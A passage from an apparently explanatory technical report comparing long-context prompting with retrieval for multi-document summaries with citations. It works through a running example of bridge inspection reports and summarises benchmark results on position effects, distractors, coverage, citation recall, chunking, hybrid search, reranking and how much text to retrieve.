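| School maths | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| General knowledge | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Distance doesn't fully explain the losses either. When Du and colleagues put the blank spaces first and the evidence directly before the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. They relate these losses to an explanation from earlier work, that positions are unevenly spread in training.

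Larger models of the period held up much better. With 30,000 blank spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths, 1 point on general knowledge and none on the sums. Gemini 2.0 lost about 4 points on general knowledge but gained 6 on school maths. Applying the figures in the table to a current commercial model would be wrong.

The study's problems also had one right answer each, and none involved writing a summary. In a summary, the most likely equivalent is that the model finds the evidence but combines it incorrectly. For example, it might cite all six reports that discuss how often to clear the drains, but wrongly write that the inspectors agreed on twice a year. A reader who checks only whether the citations exist would miss the mistake.

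As a remedy, Du and colleagues propose having the model first copy out the relevant evidence, then answer from a new, shorter prompt containing only that evidence and the question. On school maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained less on a harder test, in which it had to find answers among many documents. Its accuracy rose from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000.

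For the bridges, the model would first copy every sentence about drainage with its report number. If the 38 mentions average 40 tokens each, the extracts would total about 1,500 tokens, which a second prompt could use to produce the summary. Anything the model fails to copy will be missing from the summary, and the method only works where the copying is accurate. However, a person can check the extracts against the reports.

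### Similar documents

Real distractors are worse than blank space because they can look like the right document. For example, a report on river flooding under a bridge shares many words with a report on blocked drains.

*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the damage comes from this resemblance. Each prompt held 20 excerpts of about 50 words, one of which contained the answer to a question. In the hard version, the other 19 were the excerpts that a word-matching search ranked closest to the question. In the easier version, the researchers kept four of those and replaced the other 15 with poorly matching excerpts from the same collection. Both versions were about 1,500 tokens long, so length could not explain a difference in results.

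| Share of exact answers | Right excerpt alone | With 15 poor matches and 4 close ones | With 19 close matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 30.5% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.5% | 26.5% | 22.0% |

Replacing all but four of the close matches recovered 6 points for Phi-2 and 4.5 for Qwen, though the Qwen gain could be due to chance. A more lenient score, which counts a reply as correct if the answer appears anywhere in it, rose by 7 points for Phi-2 and 9 for Qwen. Resemblance therefore caused some of the loss, but most of the loss remained after the swap. The four close matches still in the prompt may account for some of it.

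Both models are tiny by current standards. The effect nearly vanished for Qwen when the excerpts grew from 50 words to 80, probably because the extra text made it clearer which excerpt answered the question. This may favour putting complete reports in the prompt, since they keep their context.

When similar documents do confuse a model, its errors tend to be real details from the wrong place. In the maths experiment by Zhang and colleagues, five of the models worked on a problem surrounded by other problems. When the problem was in the middle, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to one of its neighbours, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Similarly, a summary of bridge reports might attach a pipe width from one report to a different bridge. Such an error is hard to spot because the number does appear in the documents. Checking the claim against the cited report catches it,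 but searching the whole set for the number would not.

### Off-topic lines and falling coverage

The study by Belem and colleagues is the closest to the engineer's task, because they asked models for topic summaries of several documents and counted what the summaries contained. They gave five models sets of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 documents, with 500 sets of each size for both news and conversations. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B, all from 2024 or earlier. Each document was about 750 words long, so even the largest sets had only about 10,000 tokens.

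On average, 20% to 45% of lines matched no expected point for news, depending on the model and the size of the set, and 52% to 75% matched none for conversations. Belem and colleagues checked errors by hand on sets of two news articles and found that only 0% to 9% were outright fabrications. None of the 55 errors from GPT-4o in the basic test were.

A further 9% to 37% of the errors misrepresented a detail, for example by turning one person's opinion into a general claim. These errors are also unfaithful, and they made up 22% of GPT-4o's errors. If that proportion held wherever 20% to 45% of the lines matched nothing, about 4% to 10% of all lines would misstate their source. This estimate is rough because the hand check covered small sets, but it is far below 45%.

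As the sets grew from two documents to ten, the share of unmatched lines stayed within about 5 percentage points for most models and rose by up to 10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, while coverage fell clearly. Belem and colleagues attribute this to the number of lines not keeping up with the number of points in the documents. Suppose a model always writes ten lines, three of which match nothing. The other seven can cover 88% of the points if the documents contain eight, but only 50% if they contain 14. A stable error rate can therefore hide a growing number of omissions, and a fixed length limit makes this worse.

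Lines near the end of a summary were the least reliable. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to close with one or two lines of general lessons that matched no expected point. The first few lines were also slightly weaker than those just after them, because models opened with broad introductory remarks. Asking for no introduction or conclusion, as in the prompt above, is meant to prevent both problems. Cleaning up the summaries afterwards helped little. Of the methods the researchers tried on two-document sets, keeping only the first five lines worked best overall, but it improved GPT-4o's F1 score by only about 2.5 points. Across the methods, the share of unmatched lines fell by up to 7 points, but coverage also fell by up to 6 points.

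The models had particular trouble when asked for points that appeared in more than one document. Their summaries were shorter, but the share of unmatched lines rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. Most of the errors in the hand-checked news summaries were points that appeared in only one document. An engineer who wants the faults that several inspectors reported would do better to ask for a list of every fault with its report numbers, and then count the reports for each fault.

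### Topics the documents never discuss

A user may ask for a summary on drainage when none of the reports discuss it. Belem and colleagues tested this case with 250 samples, each with a topic that fitted the general theme of its documents but appeared in none of them. GPT-4o wrote a summary instead of declining up to 44% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B did best, declining in about 71% of the news samples.

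Larger sets made unwanted summaries more common, especially with conversations. This is probably because larger sets contain more material that is nearly on the topic, although the study didn't test that explanation. The researchers also mention language models' tendency to go along with whatever a user assumes.

The result would be a fluent paragraph about, say, earthquake damage, assembled from remarks about cracks and settlement. Its citations might lead to real sentences about cracks. The only error would be attributing the damage to an earthquake, which no inspector did, and readers could not detect this error from the summary alone.

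### Which faults have shrunk

Position affects large recent models much less, at least when they answer questions. Li and colleagues repeated the *Lost in the Middle* design with 20 documents and 500 questions in each of four languages, moving the document that contained the answer through five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the small Qwen3 1.7B. Gaps as small as the first two are probably partly due to chance, although most models still did slightly better when the document was near the start or end. DeepSeek-V4's gap was wider in Arabic, at 6.2 points.

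The researchers had picked the other 19 documents at random, so the right one was easier to recognise than it would be among 100 bridge reports. They also found that letting a model reason at length before answering flattened the curve further. In 65 questions where DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without, the most common identifiable cause was that the documents conflicted and the model had failed to compare them when it answered directly. Conflicts matter in a summary, so this is a good reason to turn reasoning on, even though it takes longer and costs more.

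Zhang and colleagues report less reassuring results. In 64,000 tokens of text with solved maths problems as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash scored 96% with its task at the end but 8% with the task in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell from 100% to 68%, while three other new models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, stayed within 4 points. But when the filler was unanswered problems, all four new models lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the length. A prompt full of unanswered questions leaves some doubt about which one to answer. Inspection reports rarely create that doubt, but questionnaires and interview transcripts could, so the request should be clearly separated from them.

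Models have become much better at finding passages in very long prompts. In OpenAI's MRCR test, eight near-identical items are hidden in a long conversation, and the model must reproduce a particular one. Between 512,000 and 1 million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 96.3%. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, still well above the size of the bridge set, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. The test combines length with close resemblance, the two conditions that caused difficulty for the small models in the earlier experiments.

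Longer prompts seem to impair a model's ability to combine information more than its ability to find it. The blog Agentpedia quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5 on GraphWalks, a test whose prompt contains a long list of links between points. When the model had to list every point with a link to a given one, its F1 was 97.5 at 1 million tokens. This task resembles collecting every report that mentions ice, but with no prose to interpret. When the model had to follow links through several steps, its F1 was 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million.

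None of these newer tests asks for a summary, and none includes a topic that the documents leave out. The 44% figure is for GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and GPT-6 Astra may do much better. An engineer can check this by requesting summaries on 20 topics that the reports never discuss. Even if the model declines all 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 16% by the Wilson formula.

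## Retrieving passages first

A model may overlook a finding even when it reads all 100 bridge reports. Searching first can also cause omissions, because the model never receives a finding that the search fails to return. Several settings affect how often the search misses findings, and some that prevent omissions make the citations less complete.

### Finding one passage and finding all of them

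Suppose that four passages bear on a request and the search finds each one with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Then:

- chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8%
- chance of finding all four = 0.8⁴ = 41%

If the engineer only wants to know whether water ever freezes on a footway, and all four passages mention it, this search will almost certainly succeed. But if the passages contain four different findings, the summary will miss at least one 59% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues found the same gap in real searches of news articles. The top ten passages included at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but every needed fact for only 19%.

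Repetition makes omissions less likely. If m reports contain a finding and the search finds each mention with probability p, the chance of finding at least one mention is 1 − (1 − p)^m. Each of the seven drainage points appears in five or six reports, which makes a large difference:

| Chance of finding each mention | All seven points, if each were in only one report | All seven points, with five or six reports each | All six reports of ice |
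|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.02% | 33% | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 84% | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 21% | 99.9% | 26% |

Repetition does not help citations in the same way. If the search finds half of the mentions, the model receives, on average, half of the right reports for each point, so source recall cannot average more than 50%. The search can also easily miss disagreements. Only reports 12 and 77 recommend clearing the drains once a year, and at p = 0.5 the search has a 25% chance of missing both.

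Real searches don't miss passages at random, though. If the inspectors described the ice without mentioning drains or pipes, a search for "drainage" could rank all six passages too low to be retrieved, despite the repetition. Searches can also miss findings that appear in only one report, because most first-stage search methods favour documents with common points, according to *LANCER* (2026), which proposes a reranker for report writing.

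### A starting setup

These settings are a reasonable first attempt for the bridge reports. The evidence for them comes from separate experiments, so the engineer should test the combination on a few requests.

1. Split each report into passages of about 256 tokens. Attach the report number, bridge, date and section heading to every passage.
2. Have a model turn the request into about ten narrower questions, such as "Where does water freeze?" and "What blocks the drains?"
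3. Search for the request and for each question, using both keywords and embeddings. Merge the results into a list of about 100 passages.
4. Rerank the list.
5. Go down the list and add the complete report behind each passage to the prompt, until the reports total about 30,000 tokens.
6. Label the reports, put them in date order and place the request last.

For much longer documents, step 5 should add the passage and its neighbouring text instead of the complete document.

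### Passages or whole documents

The system can search one unit of text, such as a passage, and give the model another, such as the whole document. Passages are usually safer to search. A single embedding for a long document on several subjects mostly reflects its main themes, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains, so the search has trouble finding minor details. In a search for drainage problems, a report with eight paragraphs on steelwork and two sentences on a blocked drain could easily rank below the cutoff. The summary would then omit the drain if no other report mentions it, or lack a citation to this report if others do.

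The best passage size depends on the request. In *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026), searches for exam-style facts worked best with passages of 128 tokens, while scientific questions benefited from passages of up to 2,048. Averaged over all requests, size made almost no difference. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) also found that passage size correlated only weakly with success in searches across a collection (0.08 to 0.18), but more strongly in searches within one long document (0.41 to 0.57). An engineer with 100 short reports therefore has little reason to spend much time tuning passage size.

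Passages take fewer tokens to read than whole reports. The 38 drainage mentions fit in at most 38 passages, or just under 10,000 tokens, while the 23 reports that contain them total about 23,000. But 15 of those reports mention drainage twice, so a system that keeps only the best passage from each report could lose 15 of the 38 mentions.

A compromise is to search small passages and return the larger ones around them. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes a version that searches 128-token passages and returns 256-token ones. It also describes letting neighbouring passages overlap by a quarter of their length, so that a sentence near a boundary keeps some of its context. Overlap is unnecessary if the model will receive the complete report.

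### Keyword, embedding or hybrid search

Keyword search usually means BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the request and gives rare words more weight. If inspectors describe the same fault in different words, keyword search tends to find only some of their reports, and the summary will lack citations to the others.

Hybrid search runs both and merges the two rankings. The most common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each passage the score

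1 ÷ (60 + keyword rank) + 1 ÷ (60 + embedding rank)

A passage that ranks 1st by embeddings and 40th by keywords scores 0.026, which puts it below a passage that ranks 10th on both lists and scores 0.029. This ordering is sensible if the two searches are equally reliable, but it makes the results worse if the embedding search was right about the first passage.

Chauhan and Agarwal (2026), in *The Fusion Tax*, measured the harm on seven public search collections. Reciprocal rank fusion ranked documents worse on average than embeddings alone on five. A weighted average with 70% of the weight on the embedding score did better than embeddings alone on all seven, although it made the ranking worse for 8% to 21% of individual queries.

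Most of that harm came from the order of the results. Overall, the top ten contained at least as many relevant documents with the weighted average as with embeddings alone, and the number fell for only 1% to 7% of queries. A model that reads every result before writing a summary should be less sensitive to order than a person who reads only the first two, but Chauhan and Agarwal did not test written answers.

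Other results are mixed. In one test in *AB-RAG* (2026), on clean encyclopedia text, embeddings alone put 92.9% of the needed passages in the top five, compared with 88.2% for hybrid search and 73.6% for keywords. By contrast, *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports a substantial gain from adding a word-based search, which recovered passages with names and exact terms. In *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026), hybrid search for every question performed better than a rule that chose a search method for each one. For a summary that draws on dozens of results, hybrid search weighted towards embeddings is a sensible default, because a passage that only one method finds still has a fair chance of being included.

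### Reranking and repeated findings

A reranker processes the request and a passage together instead of comparing their embeddings. In a harder *AB-RAG* test with a larger collection to search, reranking raised the share of needed passages in the hybrid search's top five from 79.8% to 86.6%. Laban and colleagues' summaries also improved when a reranker selected the documents.

A reranker can't recover a passage that the first search didn't return, so that search should return many more candidates than the reranker will keep. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* found that small candidate lists limited the gains from reranking, but lists of 500 to 1,000 introduced noise.

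Most rerankers score each passage separately, so the top ten passages could all describe the same problem, such as blocked drains. Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026) tried to prevent this in *Decompose, Estimate, Select*. A language model split each request into ten questions, and a second model estimated which documents answered which questions. The system then chose the document that answered the most questions and repeatedly added the one that answered the most remaining questions. If the estimates are right, this procedure is guaranteed to cover at least 63% as many questions as the best possible selection of the same size.

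Selecting reports for variety can leave citations incomplete. Reports 49, 52, 60 and 71 are enough to cover all seven drainage points, so a perfect selector could stop there. But those four contain only seven of the 38 mentions, which limits source recall to about 18%, and none of them recommends clearing the drains once a year. Full citations require near-duplicates, even though these add no new points. To cover every point and cite it fully, a system can choose varied reports first and then continue down the list.

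In Tu and colleagues' test on 56 requests, the ten documents from an ordinary embedding search contained 74.4% of the expected points. Training the search model to favor documents with new points raised this to 76.2%, and the full system reached 77.0%. The new points also appeared earlier in the ranking. A selector given the right answers reached 85.8% with only five documents, and adding five more did not improve the result, so the remaining points were probably missing from the 100 candidates.

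Better selection did not clearly produce more complete answers. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, wrote about a dozen sentences from each set of ten documents. On the 54 requests compared, the system's selections contained 80% of the expected points, and the answers conveyed 27%. The perfect selector's documents contained 89%, and the answers conveyed 25%. The difference between the two answer scores could be chance. With this small model and short length limit, more of the expected points were lost after retrieval than during it.

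Tu and colleagues had more success when they asked the model which documents it had underused and told it to write again. After two rounds, the answer fully conveyed 42% of the most important points, up from 34%. The share of sentences supported by their citations fell from 70% to 66%, which could be chance. A third round did not help. When the researchers instead supplied the text of the missing points, the share of supported sentences fell to 41%, because the model repeated statements it could not trace to a document.

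Anyone building such a system should therefore check the search results before reading the summary. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) does this by listing questions that a good report should answer and having a model judge which of them the retrieved text answers. If the summary leaves out ice, the fault is in the search or the selection when the retrieved text also leaves it out, and in the writing step otherwise.

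### How much to retrieve

The basic system described earlier kept 20 passages, which is too few for this request about the bridge reports. Twenty passages can come from at most 20 of the 23 relevant reports. If every mention is in a separate passage, they can contain only 20 of the 38 mentions, so even a perfect search would leave out almost half.

Keeping more results brings in more distractors. Lahmy and Yozevitch (2025), in *Replace, Don't Expand*, measured this on 200 questions that each needed facts from several Wikipedia pages. These are the results for GPT-4o with a basic search:

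| Pages kept | Share of kept pages that were needed | Share of needed pages found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 41% | 14% |
| 3 | 53% | 69% | 54% |
| 5 | 34% | 75% | 62% |

Answers kept improving even as the share of irrelevant pages rose to two thirds. Lahmy and Yozevitch's own system did better still by replacing weak results instead of adding to them. It identified missing facts, searched for them and swapped in the new pages, and it answered 74% of questions correctly using five pages. But they acknowledge that a fixed number of pages does not suit requests for exhaustive lists, and a fully cited drainage summary is such a request.

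Similarity search may also have to return much of a text to include every relevant passage. When a question required two facts that Banerjee and colleagues had hidden in a text of 1 million characters, the search had to return 920 lines, about a fifth of the text, to include both.

Pratapa and Mitamura (2025), in *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization*, developed a way to choose the amount for summaries. They used Laban and colleagues' 100-document sets and retrieved whole documents. Their method has four steps:

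1. Take a random 25% of the summary requests. Have a panel of five models read the full document sets and write three summaries for each request.
2. Keep the three summaries that agree best with the others. These are "silver" references, machine-written substitutes for the human-approved "gold" ones.
3. Run the retrieval system on the same requests with 8,000 tokens of documents, then 16,000, and so on up to 80,000. Compare its summaries with the silver references.
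4. Choose the smallest amount that scores within one standard deviation of the best.

They then tested the chosen amounts against the dataset's real reference summaries. The table gives results for the smaller of their two retrievers, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Full context | Retrieval | Tokens retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 34.1 | 37.2 | 24,000 |
| Qwen-2.5-1M 14B | 35.6 | 37.4 | 24,000 |
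| Qwen-2.5 72B | 32.5 | 36.3 | 24,000 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 33.3 | 34.5 | 40,000 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 31.9 | 35.9 | 40,000 |

For the 72B model, the gain of 3.8 points is much larger than the standard deviation across repeated runs, which was 0.5 points or less. However, the method does not always pick the best amount. With the larger retriever, it chose 80,000 tokens for Llama-3.3 70B and scored 33.3, while 32,000 tokens scored 35.8. Across both retrievers, a fixed 32,000 tokens worked about as well as the chosen amounts for the two largest models. This is the main reason the starting setup has a 30,000-token limit.

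The scores measure how much of the content matches the reference summary, not citations, so a summary could score higher while citing fewer of the right documents. Each planted point appears in at least five documents, which gave the search several chances to find it. Real documents with findings that appear only once would probably need a larger allowance. All the models are from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may lose less by reading everything.

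Pratapa and Mitamura also tried smaller samples and found that about nine requests were usually enough, so an engineer could repeat the procedure with a current model at modest cost. Counting correct citations at each length, as well as matching content, would also be useful.

### Order and document information

A reranked list normally puts the best result first. That order is fine for a prompt of only a few thousand tokens, but with 30 complete reports, the earlier advice on document order and the shuffling test from the audit both apply.

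If the model receives passages instead of complete reports, the system should group them by report and restore their original order. Otherwise the model could attribute a fault to the wrong bridge. Banerjee and colleagues tested a version of this on research papers by putting each retrieved paragraph back under its paper's title, abstract and section heading, and marking where text was left out. On 38 questions that identified a paper by its author or part of its title, four of five models scored higher with this structure. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0.474 to 0.566, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.513 to 0.474. Each change is fewer than four questions, so the benefit is plausible but uncertain.

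Adding information about the whole document to each passage before indexing it can also help the search. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) describes this method, called contextual retrieval. A search for the Mill Lane bridge can then find a passage about it that never names it. Each passage must keep its report number through every later step so that the model can cite the report.

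### How much of each source the model reads

Some systems cut each result down to a short extract to save tokens, which can remove the evidence. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 ways of presenting Wikipedia pages to a question-answering model. The full pages, with minor trimming, still supported the known answer in 98.6% of cases. Extracts of about 100 words around the best-matching sentence supported it in only 53% of cases when keyword matching chose the sentence, and in 74% when a reranker did. Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy was 81% with the full pages, 61% with the keyword-matched extracts and 68% with the reranker's extracts.

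A 70-billion-parameter model that read each page along with the question wrote even shorter extracts, yet these kept the answer in 95% of cases and accuracy was 81%, so length alone didn't cause the loss. But preparing these extracts took about a minute per question. Poor extracts would probably harm a summary more, because a summary needs many facts and each of these questions needed only one.

In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) tested how a model's citations changed with the number of characters it saw from each source, and with whether it searched for sources or was given the right ones directly. In each of 63 tasks, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model running on a laptop, received the title and abstract of a research paper as a question and wrote a cited brief from a collection of 1,062 papers. The right sources were the papers cited in the original paper, 17.7 per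 task on average.

| Sources | Characters shown | Support | Source recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 400 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Retrieved | 1,500 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Right papers supplied | 400 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Right papers supplied | 1,500 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Support here counts only cited claims, so it leaves out the sentences without citations, which made up more than half of each brief. Showing more text made the citations more reliable, with most of the gain between 400 and 800 characters, but it did not help the model cite more of the right papers. The reason follows from a simple identity:

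source recall = retrieval recall × share of the retrieved right sources that the brief cites

Retrieval recall is the share of the right sources that the search finds. In Chaganti's test it was 0.432, or about 7.6 of the 17.7 right papers. The model cited about 92% of those, or 7.0 papers, which gives a source recall of 0.40. Even if the model had cited every right paper it received, source recall would have reached only 0.43.

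If a better search found 80% of the right papers and the model still cited 92% of them, source recall would rise to 0.74. That estimate is probably too optimistic. When Chaganti supplied the right papers directly, the model cited only about 60% of them, so the share cited may fall as the number of good sources grows.

The percentages are for one small model, and an automatic judge decided what counted as support. A second automatic judge agreed with the first on 75% of claims and found a similar rise, from 0.44 to 0.61, but nobody compared either judge with human labels on these papers. The first 400 characters of each paper contain the title and the start of the abstract, so the improvement may come partly from including later material, not just more text. Even with 1,500 characters, 42% of the cited claims lacked support.

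Showing 1,100 more characters from each of 20 sources adds about 5,500 tokens, which costs roughly five cents at GPT-6 Astra's list price. But a complete bridge report has about 4,500 characters, so Chaganti's longer setting would show only the first third and still omit a section on drainage near the end.

Chaganti also tested whether repairing a finished brief could make up for weak sources. These briefs were shorter and used the low-text setting, so the figures aren't comparable with those above.

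| Version | Support | Source recall | Support × source recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.437 | 0.385 | 0.168 |
| Unsupported claims dropped | 0.689 | 0.267 | 0.184 |
| Weak claims rewritten | 0.659 | 0.299 | 0.197 |
| Citations reattached | 0.672 | 0.275 | 0.185 |

Every repair made the remaining citations more reliable, but the repaired briefs cited 22% to 31% fewer of the right sources. Chaganti concludes that no repair beat the first draft on the combined score, although the published figures show small gains. Repair would help an engineer who wants to trust each citation, but an engineer who has to grit every icy bridge would be worse off.

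## The two methods compared on summaries

Few experiments give a model the same request twice, once with search results and once with the whole set of documents, and then score both summaries. In 2024, Laban and colleagues published one of the most detailed. Retrieval gave better citations for almost every model they tested, and usually better coverage. However, their documents were easier to search than a real archive would be.

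### How the documents were made

Each set began with a topic, such as three students discussing an exam. A language model divided the topic into about nine subtopics, including managing stress, and wrote several specific points for each. Every point was expected to mention a number, a date or a name, which made it easier to recognise in a summary.

The model then wrote the documents one at a time, each around a random selection of points from different subtopics. In another check, a model looked for planted points that were missing and, in the news sets, for points that did not belong. Documents that failed were rewritten. This produced five sets of news articles and five of conversations, with 92 requests in all. The sets averaged 93,000 tokens.

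Each request covered one subtopic. The prompt specified how many lines to write, which was always the number of planted points, and called for document numbers after each line.

Nine models read the full sets, with the documents in arbitrary order. For the retrieval runs, a search ranked whole documents and the model read the highest-ranked ones, up to 15,000 tokens, or about 16 documents. Laban and colleagues chose that limit so they could include a tenth model, GPT-3.5, whose context window holds only 16,000 tokens. They tried keyword matching, two embedding models and Cohere's commercial reranker, Rerank 3. They also used random selection as a lower bound and, as an upper bound, an oracle that ranked documents by how many of the requested points they contained.

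### Scores for three models

The table shows three of the strongest models, along with two people who did the same task. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Writer | Documents read | Coverage | Citation score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Reranker's choice | 70.4 | 41.3 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | All | 66.1 | 16.2 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4o | Oracle | 76.6 | 54.6 | 43.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Reranker's choice | 76.5 | 39.4 | 31.9 |
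| Claude 3 Opus | All | 76.2 | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Oracle | 81.4 | 50.7 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Reranker's choice | 68.4 | 49.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | All | 70.0 | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Oracle | 67.6 | 64.1 | 44.6 |
| Two people | Oracle | 74.5 | 73.9 | 56.1 |

GPT-4o found nearly as many points in the full set of documents as in the reranker's selection, but it was much worse at citing their sources. Its citation score with all the documents was below the 21.9 it got with a random sixth of them.

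With full context, both parts of the citation score were low. Only 28% of the documents GPT-4o cited were correct (precision), and it cited 13% of the correct ones (recall). Each drainage point in the bridge example appears in five or six reports, so 13% recall would mean less than one correct report per line on average. Claude 3 Opus reached 31% precision and 24% recall. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 59% and 52%, and it was the only model whose citations were as good with full context as with the reranker. For the other eight models, the reranker raised the citation score by 9.5 to 27 points.

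### Whether retrieval costs coverage

Laban and colleagues describe a trade-off in which retrieval typically improves citations but reduces coverage. Their figures support the claim about citations much better than the claim about coverage. With the reranker, seven of the nine models had higher coverage than with full context, with gains ranging from a negligible 0.3 points for Claude 3 Opus to 14.4 points for Command R+. Coverage fell by half a point for Claude 3 Sonnet and by 1.6 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

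Some strong models covered less when they depended on a weaker search. Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored 1.5 to 6.6 points lower on coverage with keyword matching and with both embedding models than with full context. These models could already find most of the relevant information in the full set, so they had little to gain from a shorter prompt and missed whatever the search left out. Command R and Command R+ covered more with each of these searches than with full context, as did GPT-4o, though only slightly.

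On this evidence, engineers have a strong reason to expect less complete summaries from retrieval than from long-context prompting if they have a basic embedding search and a model that handles long prompts well, but not if they have a good reranker.

### What two people achieved

The human scores are rough because they come from only ten summaries. Two professional annotators wrote the summaries under oracle conditions, reading about 15,000 tokens instead of 93,000, because reading a full set would have taken too long. They had up to two hours per summary and could use text search. Like the models, they were told how many points to look for.

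The annotators' joint score of 56.1 was well above the best model score of 44.6, mainly because they cited 82% of the right documents, compared with 61% for Gemini 1.5 Pro under the same conditions. Precision was similar, at 79% for the annotators and 76% for Gemini. The annotators' precision stayed near 80% throughout a session while their recall kept rising, which suggests that they used the extra time to look for more documents that made the same point.

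Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o scored higher than the people on coverage, but that lead may not be real, because the judge model, GPT-4o, overrated both. Laban and colleagues compared its coverage scores with human ones and found that they were about 6 points too high for summaries by Claude 3 Opus and almost 10 points too high for its own. This matters less when the same model writes the summaries for both methods, as long as the judge overrates both equally.

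### Moving the relevant documents

In a further test, the researchers kept every document in the prompt but moved the relevant ones to the beginning or the end. These are the joint scores, with the reranker's results for comparison:

| Model | Relevant documents first | Relevant documents last | Random order | Reranker's choice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 24.1 | 11.4 | 30.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.4 | 28.0 | 18.0 | 31.9 |
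| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.1 | 38.9 | 37.9 | 36.0 |

Putting the relevant documents last doubled GPT-4o's score, but the model did even better when the reranker removed most of the other documents. Document position therefore explains much, but not all, of its poor performance with full context.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, by contrast, scored higher with all the documents in the prompt, relevant ones first, than it did under oracle retrieval (44.6). This is probably because the 15,000-token limit left some relevant documents out of the oracle selection, while the full prompt contained them all. For a model like this one, it might be better to sort the documents with a reranker and keep them all. The researchers sorted by known relevance, though, so a real reranker would help less.

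### What the design makes easier

Because points are repeated across documents, a poor search looks better than it is. If a point is in five of 100 documents and the system picks 16 at random, it has a 59% chance of picking at least one of the five. GPT-4o's coverage with randomly chosen documents was close to that, at 54%. If each point had been in only one document, a random choice would have included only 16% of the points on average.

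Every request names a subtopic, so the search always has something to match. The model also wrote each document independently, so none refers to another and each makes sense on its own. In a real archive, an inspector might write only that last year's leak had returned. A search could easily find that report but miss last year's, and the summary would then omit where the leak was.

The documents also don't disagree with each other. Laban and colleagues suggest adding conflicting points, such as students who like a study technique and students who don't, to make the task more realistic. This would probably make the task harder for both methods.

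Telling the models how many points to report keeps the summaries comparable in length, but it also removes the difficult task of deciding how many to include. In the tests by Belem and colleagues, which left the length to the models, coverage fell as the document sets grew. The 2024 scores may therefore be too high for both methods.

The 15,000-token limit put retrieval at a disadvantage. Even a perfect selection could reach a citation score of only 84, because not all the right documents fit. Pratapa and Mitamura later mostly chose to retrieve more text than this for the larger models on the same sets.

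The test can't show which method produces more unsupported claims. The researchers saw such claims in some low-scoring summaries but didn't count them.

### Four methods on three collections

*Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (Pratapa and Mitamura, 2025) compares full context and retrieval with two methods that summarise in stages. The hierarchical method summarises each document separately, then merges the summaries in groups until one remains. The incremental method updates a running summary document by document.

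The comparison used four open models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8B and 70B), Command R and Jamba 1.5 Mini. Besides the sets by Laban and colleagues, it included two collections of real news, Background and WCEP. In Background, the model reads an average of 186 earlier articles about an event and explains how it came about. In WCEP, it reads 76 articles and summarizes the event in about 34 words. Retrieval selected up to 32,000 tokens. The scores below measure how well the content matches a reference summary, on a scale from 0 to 100, and are averages over the four models.

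| Method | Sets by Laban and colleagues | Background | WCEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 32.1 | 13.6 | 30.0 |
| Retrieval | 34.2 | 13.9 | 29.5 |
| Hierarchical | 15.0 | 11.8 | 26.9 |
| Incremental | 19.2 | 10.3 | 24.7 |

Retrieval clearly outperformed full context only on the sets where each request names a subtopic. On WCEP, full context scored higher for all four models, though never by more than a point.

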